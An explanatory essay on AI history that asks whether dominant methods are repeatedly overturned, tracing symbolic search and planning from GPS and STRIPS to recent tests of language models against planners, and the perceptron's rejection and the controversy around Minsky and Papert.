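# Does the history of AI show that dominant methods are repeatedly overturned?

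## What it means for an AI method to dominate and to be overturned

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as solving problems, making plans, recognising things and using language. The mathematician John McCarthy coined the term for a workshop held at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how to reach the goal. In the 1960s the best-funded laboratories wrote programs that reasoned step by step over symbols. In the 1980s companies paid for programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Since about 2012 money and attention have gone to neural networks, which learn from examples, and most recently to very large ones that learn to predict text. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that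 followers of both the symbolic approach and neural networks thought they were on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

Many people argue that each leading approach in AI has given way to another, so today's approach, training ever larger neural networks, will probably give way too. The claim about the past can be checked, but the prediction is an inference whose strength depends on how many replacements there have been and how closely they resemble the predicted one. Replacement also differs from slowdown, since a field can speed up in the same year it changes methods. Neither one settles whether researchers' confidence in a favoured method has been a good forecast.

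### How the main methods work

A search program starts with a description of a situation, a list of permitted moves and a goal, and it tries sequences of moves until one reaches the goal. The number of possible sequences grows very fast with their length. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 810,000 sequences of four turns. Programmers therefore add a heuristic, a rule of thumb that estimates which positions are worth pursuing. Planning applies the same procedure to actions, such as the steps a robot takes to move a box from one room to another.

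An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the field, gives the example "if fever, then search for infection". A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules that match the facts of a case, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats the process. Because the rules are separate from the engine, people can revise them without rewriting the program.

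A neural network is made of many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on a result. To train the network, one gives it an example, measures the error in its output, works out how much each connection contributed to that error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. After enough examples, the connection strengths contain what the network has learned, but in a form that nobody can simply read.

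A language model is a neural network trained in this way on one task, which is to assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment) after a given stretch of text. The right answer is the word that actually comes next, so nobody has to label anything, and the training material can include a large part of the public internet. To produce text, the program picks a likely word, appends it and repeats.

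In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that came before high scores. Nobody has to specify the correct action. Video games made good early tests because they come with an automatic score, as the historian Thomas Haigh points out in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025).

These five methods mostly do different jobs and can be combined. Next-word prediction and reward are two ways to correct a neural network, and search is a way to use whatever estimates are available. DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, beat the best players of the board game Go with a program that combined a neural network, search and learning from reward. The direct competition is between written rules and learned connections, which are two ways to store a system's knowledge.

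### Kuhn's paradigms, and why AI fits them loosely

Most talk of one method overthrowing another borrows from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm, in his sense, supplies a scientific community with puzzles and the tools for solving them. Kuhn also used the word more narrowly for an exemplar, an admired achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that others imitate and measure their own work against. While a paradigm holds, researchers do "normal science", in which they work on puzzles they expect to solve and do not test the guiding ideas. They ignore or explain away results that don't fit, which Kuhn called anomalies. If especially troublesome anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and a crisis begins.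 Rival frameworks then compete, and a revolution occurs if one of them replaces the old paradigm. The new framework has to solve most of the puzzles that caused the trouble, but it may not explain everything the old one could, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss.

Parts of Kuhn's scheme fit AI well, and Dhar (2023) applies it directly in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*. In his account, the main anomaly for expert systems was that getting knowledge out of specialists could take years or even decades, and programs that learned from data removed much of that work. The shift also involved a Kuhn-loss, because an expert system can display the rules that led to its conclusion, whereas Dhar acknowledges that neural networks are particularly opaque.

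Kuhn's account of rival schools fits AI less well. He saw them as a sign of either a crisis or an immature science that has yet to find its first paradigm, but in AI they have been normal. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes symbolic AI and connectionism (the older word for work on neural networks) as the two approaches that have dominated the field since the 1950s. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh recalls helping to profile Manchester University's AI group as a student in 1994. Two of its seven members worked with neural networks, while another was so attached to formal logic that he wanted "AI" to stand for "automated inference". By the early 2010s the AI community had spread across about a dozen conferences, where two general ones had once been enough.

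Rival methods coexisted, but never on equal terms. Cardon and colleagues report that a small circle at three American universities, which favoured symbolic methods, received 75% of the money that the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA gave to AI research between 1964 and 1974. By the 1980s, according to Haigh, AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks. The people still working on them were largely in psychology and engineering departments. It therefore makes sense to call a method dominant when it has most of the field's papers, money and prestige in a period, even if its rivals survive.

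One school of AI can lead in citations while another has more money and prestige. Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for terms typical of each school, and found 65,522 symbolic publications and 106,278 connectionist ones. They then compared how many publications from each set were cited by other work. By that measure, the symbolic school led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s and the connectionists from the mid-1990s. Yet the same article describes 1995 to 2007 as a bleak time for neural network researchers, who had little institutional support and had papers refused at conferences. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the search included any publication on artificial neural networks, even applied work far from the AI conferences. Dating the changeover by citations alone would therefore put it more than a decade earlier than dating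 it by money and prestige.

AI also differs from the sciences Kuhn wrote about. His book concerned physics, chemistry and the other natural sciences, according to a Routledge guide, and he did not see the same pattern elsewhere. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, called it a "science of the artificial", which aims to build something rather than describe what exists. An experiment can contradict a theory of planetary motion, but a method of building things can only perform worse than another at a given cost, and that cost changes whenever computers get cheaper. A method that researchers had good reason to drop in 1970 may therefore deserve another look in 2010, whereas a refuted theory seldom does.

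### Three levels at which a change can happen

How often a dominant method has fallen depends on what one counts as a method. Dhar lists four paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and the general-purpose models that began with systems such as GPT-3. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three, symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning, and leaves room for others in future. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which deals only with language, also lists three. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) lists two, one inspired by logic and one by the brain. Depending on the list, the same seventy years contain three replacements, two or one. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who assigns roughly one ruling technique to each decade, gets more than any of them. The disagreement comes mostly from counting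 at different levels, not from different views of what happened.

The lowest level is a particular technique. Support vector machines, which came into use in the 1990s, sort examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Unlike neural networks, they came with a mathematical guarantee that training would find the best available solution, not just one better than similar solutions. They worked very well on small collections of data, and for about fifteen years they made neural networks unfashionable even among machine learning specialists. They did badly on large collections, and neural networks displaced them. This was a real defeat but a modest change, because both techniques learn from examples, and a researcher who switched could keep the same data, tests and measure of success.

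The term "research programme" comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who wanted to improve on both Kuhn and Karl Popper. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he remarked that critics had widely attacked Kuhn's idea that scientists may propose rival theories only in rare moments of crisis. His own account allows several programmes to compete at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, each programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive as long as the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating when they only patch up failures.

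Expert systems fit this pattern fairly well. Their hard core was the belief that expertise consists mainly of knowledge that specialists can state. When a system made mistakes, its builders kept that belief and wrote more rules, attached estimates of confidence to the conclusions or designed richer languages for the rules. The field eventually gave up a whole way of working, with its own companies, job titles (the "knowledge engineer") and standards of success.

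The level above both is the general principle of how a system gets its knowledge. Either people write it down or the system derives it from data. Cardon and colleagues explain that people included the rules in what they gave the older machines, whereas they give the newer ones examples with the desired results, and the machines produce the rules. At this level AI has changed once, from written to learned knowledge, or twice if one counts the neural network research of the 1940s and 1950s, which led in publications before the symbolic school overtook it.

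A forecast that today's method will be replaced can therefore be nearly safe at one level and very bold at another. Replacing the transformer, the type of network inside current language models, would be a change of technique. If laboratories stopped building their systems around pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training on huge amounts of text, a research programme would have ended. Neither change would mean a return to writing the knowledge by hand. Anyone who cites half a dozen replaced techniques as evidence against learning from data is using the record at one level to support a claim about another, where there are only one or two cases.

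### Overturned, absorbed, revived

A method is overturned when a rival that does the same work on different principles displaces it as the dominant method, even if the older method doesn't disappear. Engineers multiplied with slide rules until the 1970s, by sliding one scale of lengths along another. Then electronic calculators, which did the same calculations with digital circuits, replaced them.

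A method is absorbed when it stops being the leading idea but remains a working part of other systems. Steam once drove trains and mills directly. Railways stopped using steam engines, but coal and nuclear power stations still use steam to turn the turbines that may well generate a modern train's electricity.

A method is revived when it regains the lead after a period of rejection or neglect. Vinyl records lost their market to cassettes and compact discs in the 1980s, but in 2022 Americans bought more vinyl albums than CDs for the first time since 1987. Vinyl had regained the lead only among physical formats, since most people listening to music by then were streaming it, so a claim that a method has been revived should specify what it leads in.

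The three fates can overlap, as steam was overturned on the railways and absorbed in the power station. In AI, absorption is the hardest to judge, because nearly every method survives somewhere. Dhar's table of paradigms puts a plus sign in front of each new source of knowledge after the first to mark it as an addition, which fits poorly with the idea of a series of revolutions. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of a robotic hand from OpenAI that solved a Rubik's cube with neural networks and symbolic AI together. *Agentic Large Language Models* goes further and holds that today's training pipelines for language draw inspiration from the symbolic, statistical and neural paradigms. But inspiration is a weak form of survival, and a stricter test is whether the system would stop working without the older part.

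To tell what became of a method, one first needs to know who claimed what for it. A technique can lose its place without discrediting anyone's forecast if nobody offered it as a route to general intelligence. One then needs to know what the method could do at its best, since some methods failed at their task while others did it well until something did it better. It also matters what displaced the method. According to IEEE Spectrum, the market for expert systems crashed because they needed specialised hardware and could not compete with cheap desktop computers, which is weak evidence against rules as such. Finally, one has to look for what survives, including under other names. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that companies went on automating their procedures with encoded rules during the 1990s, but now called it business logic.

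## Symbolic search and planning, from 1956 to today

The first method researchers proposed as a route to general machine intelligence was search over symbols. Its best-known advocates were Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who worked in Pittsburgh at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had written a program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic. Emboldened by its success, Simon and Newell (1958) announced in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" such machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The paper is the text of a speech Simon gave at a banquet of operations researchers on 14 November 1957.

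It contains four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, though a person had posed the problem |
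| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date. A computer in Illinois was already composing in 1957, but Simon didn't say which critics would judge |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | Partly true of research on memory and problem solving by the mid-1970s, but never of most of psychology |

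The speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein. Only the chess prediction has a clear test. It came true almost thirty years after the deadline, with Deep Blue's victory on 11 May 1997, a date given by Hoekenga in *Mind over Machine*. In an email exchange about the speech a year later (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, for the same reasons. His assessment is generous, because the ten-year limit was part of each forecast.

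### The General Problem Solver

The same team's next program, from about 1957, was the General Problem Solver (GPS). It separated the procedure for solving problems from the details of any one task, so the procedure could work on any task described in the right form.

The program used means-ends analysis. It compared its present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it couldn't perform the operation yet, it applied the same procedure to the smaller goal of making the operation possible.

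In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon illustrated the idea with a school equation. In 5x + 3 = 2x + 12, for example, the 2x on the right is a difference, because a solution must have the form "x = some number". Subtracting 2x from both sides leaves 3x + 3 = 12. The 3 on the left is the next difference, and subtracting it from both sides leaves 3x = 9. Dividing by 3 gives x = 3. The program never has to guess a number, because each operation keeps the solution unchanged and brings the equation closer to the required form. Newell and Simon got many of the ideas for GPS from studying transcripts of volunteers they had asked to think aloud while solving problems.

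The lecture, published in 1976, turned this practice into a theory: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is a machine that holds physical patterns (the symbols), joins them into larger structures, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those structures. The structures must also stand for things, meaning that the system can use them to affect an object or to behave in ways that depend on it. "Sufficient" meant that any large enough system of this kind could, with the right organisation, show general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, would turn out on analysis to be such a system.

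Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical claim that could be false. Their evidence was the growing list of working programs, the success of similar models in psychology, and the lack of a well-specified alternative. They discussed behaviourism and Gestalt psychology but found both too vague. Within AI, the rival had been the perceptron, an early neural network. They also hypothesised that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, and most of the practical trouble came from this second hypothesis.

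### STRIPS and a problem with three blocks

In the late 1960s, a group at the Stanford Research Institute was building Shakey, a wheeled robot that had to find its way between rooms and push boxes around. To do this, it needed a much fuller description of its surroundings than a puzzle-solving program did. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a planner that combined GPS's style of search with a program for proving theorems in logic.

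STRIPS represents a state of the world as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can act. It also has a delete list of facts that stop being true and an add list of facts that become true. To work out the result of an action, the program removes the facts on the delete list, adds those on the add list and leaves all others unchanged.

Suppose that block C sits on block A, block B stands by itself, and A and B are both on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The robot can move one block at a time, and only a block that is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. This plan works:

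| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | C is on A; C is clear | C is on A | C is on the table; A is clear |
| Move B from the table to C | B is on the table; B is clear; C is clear | B is on the table; C is clear | B is on C |
| Move A from the table to B | A is on the table; A is clear; B is clear | A is on the table; B is clear | A is on B |

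Finding the plan is harder than checking it. A planner in the style of GPS starts from what is missing, which here is "A is on B" and "B is on C". Suppose it works on "A is on B" first. According to the add lists, moving A onto B would achieve this, but A isn't clear, so clearing A becomes a subgoal. The planner moves C to the table, then puts A on B. When it turns to "B is on C", it can't move B because A is on top of it. It has to take A off, move B onto C and put A back, which makes five actions instead of three. Starting with "B is on C" doesn't help, since that builds a pile on top of A which the robot must then take apart.

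This puzzle, known as the Sussman anomaly, became the standard demonstration that a planner can't always achieve its goals one at a time. Two decades later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) acknowledged the weakness behind it: STRIPS chose promising actions by their add lists and ignored what the delete lists would undo.

### Why the programs stalled on larger problems

Three blocks can form 13 arrangements, while ten can form 58,941,091. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. If every situation allows B actions, there are B^D sequences of D actions. Chess allows about 30 moves a turn, so looking ahead ten turns (five by each player) means examining 30^10 sequences, or about 590 trillion. A computer that examined a million a second would need almost 19 years. One a thousand times faster could look only two turns further ahead in the same time.

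Heuristics and pruning help a great deal. Chess programs from about 1958 used alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as the program finds one reply that makes it worse than a move already examined. At best, this reduces the 590 trillion to about 49 million. But the work still grows exponentially, multiplying by 30 with each further pair of turns. Newell and Simon conceded that selective search usually only postpones the explosion.

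Newell and Simon concluded from this that brute force was a much less promising way to play good chess than it had once seemed. Grandmasters, they noted, seldom consider more than a hundred branches, while programs sometimes grew trees of a million or more. A master seemed to recognise something like 50,000 patterns on the board, which made much of the search unnecessary. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov with special chips that examined around 200 million positions a second, helped by rules that people had written for judging positions. Simon's most famous prediction came true largely through a method he had come to doubt, after computers had become fast enough to make it work.

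The frame problem was a different kind of difficulty, and faster computers did little to solve it. In *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained it using a system by their colleague Cordell Green, who had written actions and their effects entirely in logic. A logical statement that the robot has moved to the door implies nothing about where the boxes are. The programmer has to add a statement that boxes stay in place when the robot moves, and similar statements for every other property and action. Twenty actions and fifty properties could require close to a thousand such statements. Worse, the program might have to use them after every step to prove that a box had not moved.

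With add and delete lists, the programmer no longer has to write these statements, because whatever an action doesn't mention is assumed to stay the same. But if a cup stands on a box, pushing the box also moves the cup, and the programmer has to account for that when writing the lists. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged in 1993 that STRIPS allowed only one action at a time, treated actions as instantaneous, and assumed that nothing changed unless the robot changed it. They called their answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed". Shakey often ended up in a different state from the one in its plan, so they added a monitor that checked after each action whether the rest of the plan could still succeed.

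### The Lighthill report and its critics

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who studied fluid flow, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His report was published with several replies as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill found some respectable progress in advanced automation and in computer models of the nervous system, although both had often fallen short of expectations. Work on robots and general problem solving was supposed to join these two areas into a single field, but he thought its results and the reasons for doing it were even more disappointing.

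According to the encyclopaedia article *Lighthill report*, the technical complaint was that the combinatorial explosion made general procedures impractically slow, so a program needed detailed rules for each problem. Lighthill expected that within 25 years automation would be ordinary engineering, models of the nervous system would belong to psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would have abandoned the work between these two areas.

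An overview accompanying the online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Britain's next attempt at a major programme began with a meeting in September 1982. American funding also shrank in the 1970s. A few years earlier, in 1967, Marvin Minsky of MIT had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, according to IEEE Spectrum.

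John McCarthy debated Lighthill in front of BBC cameras at the Royal Institution in June 1973, and also answered him in print in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected there that Lighthill's scheme had no place for AI's main scientific aim, the study of problem solving itself, whether by neurons or transistors. He pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is by definition a device for reducing it. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft as a case where conventional engineering did better than AI. McCarthy replied that those systems rely on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on an unprepared dirt strip with possible cows on it would need AI.

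One of these replies, that the explosion was known from the start, does not answer the charge that nobody had found a general way around it. McCarthy himself conceded that belief in general schemes such as GPS had led to published predictions and that the inventors "were mistaken". He wrote that he wished such people would state their hopes more cautiously. He had his own forecast pending at the time, a £250 bet that computer chess would improve substantially by 1978. He lost it when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program that year. In 1983 a machine called Belle became the first to earn a master's rating, according to *can we solve chess one day* (2010).

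Lighthill's 25-year forecast also failed. In 1998, when that period ended, many people in university departments were working on robots and problem solving, and NASA had driven a small rover on Mars the year before.

### Planning as a specialised technology

Planning researchers carried on with the narrower aim of quickly finding action sequences for any problem in a standard format. That format, the Planning Domain Definition Language, keeps the main parts of STRIPS. One file describes the types of object and the available actions, and another gives the starting state and the goal. Since 1998 researchers have held competitions in which they run planners on the same sets of problems.

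The biggest improvement of that period came from using the mistake in STRIPS to estimate how far a state is from the goal. A heuristic planner ignores the delete lists of actions when it makes this estimate. This makes the problem much easier, because nothing the planner achieves is ever undone, and the planner uses the length of a solution to the easier problem as its estimate for the real one.

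In the three-block problem, the robot has three possible first moves. The simplified problem needs two more actions if the robot puts C on the table, and three if it puts C on B or B on C. The planner therefore tries the correct move first, even though no one wrote a rule about blocks. Later planners added further guidance. LAMA, which Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal described in 2010, also looks for landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the blocks problem, "A is clear" is a landmark.

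Planning also found practical uses. During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, the US military used a program called DART to plan and schedule transport. In May 1999, NASA let an experimental program called Remote Agent, which included a planner, run the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of several days. Neither system came close to solving problems in general, as GPS was meant to. They show that planning was useful where engineers could describe the possible actions and their effects in advance.

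### Language models take the planners' tests

When language models became widely available, planning researchers already had a way to test them, because software can check a plan without human judgement. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports an early test by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and BLOOM, an openly available model. The paper describes "dismal performance" from all three models, and further training on examples made little difference. The same group published PlanBench, a collection of test problems that many later studies used. Its block-stacking problems involve at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer, so failing them was a serious weakness.

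In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, and they added newer models to it in 2026. They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 planning competition, including block stacking, lifts, planetary rovers and deliveries, and generated 45 new problems of each kind so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. The largest block-stacking problems had 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than a thousand steps. Each model received the formal description, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common errors, and had one attempt without other software. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan the models produced.

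The researchers then replaced all the meaningful names, such as "truck" or "drive", with random strings. This does not affect a conventional planner, which never uses the meaning of a name, but it removes clues that a language model could use.

| System | Type | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 | 234 |
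| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 is too large to dismiss, but the lead over the planners is much less secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-problem lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a simple domain about collecting tools and tightening nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Without Spanner, the planner leads by 204 to 200. It was also well ahead on lifts (45 to 36) and rovers (31 to 16).

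Memory of similar problems might explain some of the models' success. In four of the eight domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names. It never did so in the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer problems there than with ordinary names, so recall can't be the whole explanation.

The planners still need far fewer computing resources. They run on one processor core and often finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. A language model also offers no guarantee that its plan is valid, or that it will find a plan when one exists. The test accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

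### What became of the claim and of the tools

Symbolic search lost its place as a general theory of how to build intelligence. The leading systems no longer depend on people to design the symbols, write out the actions and program the search. Expert systems, the first to displace it, were also symbolic, but relied more on stored knowledge and less on search. Newell and Simon were already moving in that direction in 1976, when they wrote that expert performance would probably need very large stores of knowledge. As a planning method, symbolic search had no serious general-purpose rival of a different kind until about 2025, some fifty years after it lost its standing as a general theory.

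Newell and Simon meant the physical symbol system hypothesis as a specific claim about the design of intelligent machines, and that claim has done badly. A defender could still cite language models as support, since they run on general-purpose computers and training may have produced a symbol system that nobody had to write. When Gemini 3.1 Pro solves a stacking problem, for example, it often writes out the familiar strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom. But a hypothesis loose enough to fit both a hand-written planner and a trained network doesn't help researchers decide which to build.

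Symbolic tools survive, though seldom inside language models. DeepMind's Go program has absorbed search and would play much worse without it. In the planning test, the models worked without a planner, and a symbolic program, VAL, checked their answers. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, expects more of this division of labour, with people using symbols mainly to specify what they want from a machine and verify what it did. Sun argues from an imagined road junction full of self-driving cars and offers no measurements, but VAL's role fits the description well.

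## The perceptron's rejection and the return of neural networks, 1957 to 1990

The group that built Shakey started out with neural networks. In the early 1960s its engineers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on a learning machine called Minos, and they took up symbolic planning only after Minos stalled. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the perceptron, had encouraged them when they began Minos. According to Communications of the ACM, he was at first as prominent as Newell, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy.

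### The perceptron and its learning rule

Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, with money from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research (ONR). The sociologist Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes the Mark I, the room-sized machine that Rosenblatt's team built there. Its "retina" was a grid of 400 light sensors. Fixed wires, most of them connected at random, ran from the sensors to 512 association units, each of which switched on when it received enough signals. Connections of adjustable strength ran from the association units to eight output units, and small electric motors turned the dials that set the strengths. Only these adjustable connections changed during learning, so researchers call the perceptron a single-layer network.

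An output unit fires if the weighted sum of its incoming signals reaches a threshold. Rosenblatt's rule changes the connection strengths, or weights, only after a mistake:

change in weight = step size × (right answer − output) × input

Here 1 means "on" and 0 means "off". If the unit should have fired but didn't, the weights of all active connections go up by one step. If it fired when it shouldn't have, they go down by one step.

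Suppose a unit with two inputs should fire only when both are on, which is the logical function "and". Its threshold is 3, the step size is 1, and the weights start at 3 and 0.

| Inputs | Weights before | Total | Output | Right answer | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2, 1 |
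| 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1 |

With weights of 2 and 1, the unit gets every case right and the learning stops. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights solves the problem, his rule always finds one after a finite number of corrections.

In July 1958, before the perceptron machine had been built, Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated version on an IBM computer at a press event in Washington. It learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also reported Rosenblatt's forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and, after one more difficult step, translate speech instantly.

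Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had written in 1959 that the perceptron could have original ideas. He was more cautious in his technical work. He acknowledged that the machine grouped shapes by how much they overlapped on its retina, so it could not recognise a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems.

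### What Minsky and Papert proved

The simplest task a single layer cannot perform is exclusive-or, in which a unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the two weights a and b, and suppose the unit fires when the weighted total reaches a threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so t is greater than 0. Each input alone must make it fire, so a and b are each at least t. With both inputs on, the total is therefore at least 2t, which is more than t, and the unit fires when it should not. No weights can solve the problem, however the unit is trained.

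Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had joined him at MIT, extended this kind of reasoning to whole images in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They assumed that each association unit received input from only a small part of the retina, because the perceptron was supposed to produce its output by combining local information.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity, which is whether the number of lit points is odd or even, only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the retina. With two points, parity is the same as exclusive-or. They also proved that to tell whether the lit points form a single piece, a property called connectedness, a perceptron needs at least one unit connected to a number of points that grows with the retina. On a grid of 100 by 100, that number is many hundreds.

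For units that each receive input from only a small circle, the connectedness proof works much like the one for exclusive-or. It uses a figure with three long parallel lines, one above another. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece if one stroke goes up and the other down, but in two pieces if both go the same way, because one line is then left unattached.

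The output unit must not fire when both strokes are up. Moving either stroke down on its own must raise the total enough to make the unit fire. No association unit receives input from both ends, so moving both strokes down adds the two increases together, and the output unit fires even though the figure is in two pieces.

These proofs are still valid, but they don't cover networks that can also adjust the connections to units between input and output, now called hidden units. One hidden unit is enough to compute exclusive-or. It fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. If the direct connections have weights of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, either input alone gives a total of 1, while both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

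Researchers knew this well before 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show the limits of single layers, and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. But researchers lacked a reliable way to train these deeper networks. Minsky and Papert offered only a conjecture about them. They thought it important "to elucidate (or reject) our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in deeper networks.

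David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception could reasonably fail at that too. His more important objection was that Minsky and Papert had treated the single layer as the final design, although Rosenblatt's group saw it as a first step.

### How the controversy ended

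*The Perceptron* (2026), a magazine article from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the familiar account in which Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* triggered the first "AI winter", a long break in neural network research and funding. The dates in Olazaran's thesis don't fit this account very well, because two of the three main American groups had already left the subject when the book came out.

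At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group had its own learning rule for single layers and tried to extend it. Widrow remembered trying repeatedly, and he told Olazaran that he stopped because they had not succeeded. From about 1965 he used the rule in antennas that learned to filter out interference, and other engineers later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines. The SRI group ran out of money for Minos in 1966 and hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI.

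Minsky and Papert had presented or published many of their criticisms years before the book came out. They were also competing for money. Minsky recalled that neural network researchers had been seeking funds for bigger machines, and Papert acknowledged in 1988 that he and Minsky had wanted to keep money and effort from being wasted on them. An official who had worked at ONR remembered that it could offer around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's ARPA, which backed symbolic AI, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. The same official said Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971, while still working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak.

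Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the rise of symbolic AI determined how people interpreted *Perceptrons*. Researchers took the book's proofs about a limited kind of network as grounds for abandoning neural networks altogether. That interpretation also helped justify symbolic AI researchers' claim to the field's money and authority.

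His evidence for this is good, but his method rules out part of the opposing explanation. His thesis treats technical superiority as a result of the controversy, so it can't explain how the controversy ended. Readers who don't share that premise can give more weight to his own interviews, in which Widrow and the SRI researchers describe a technical problem they had tried and failed to solve.

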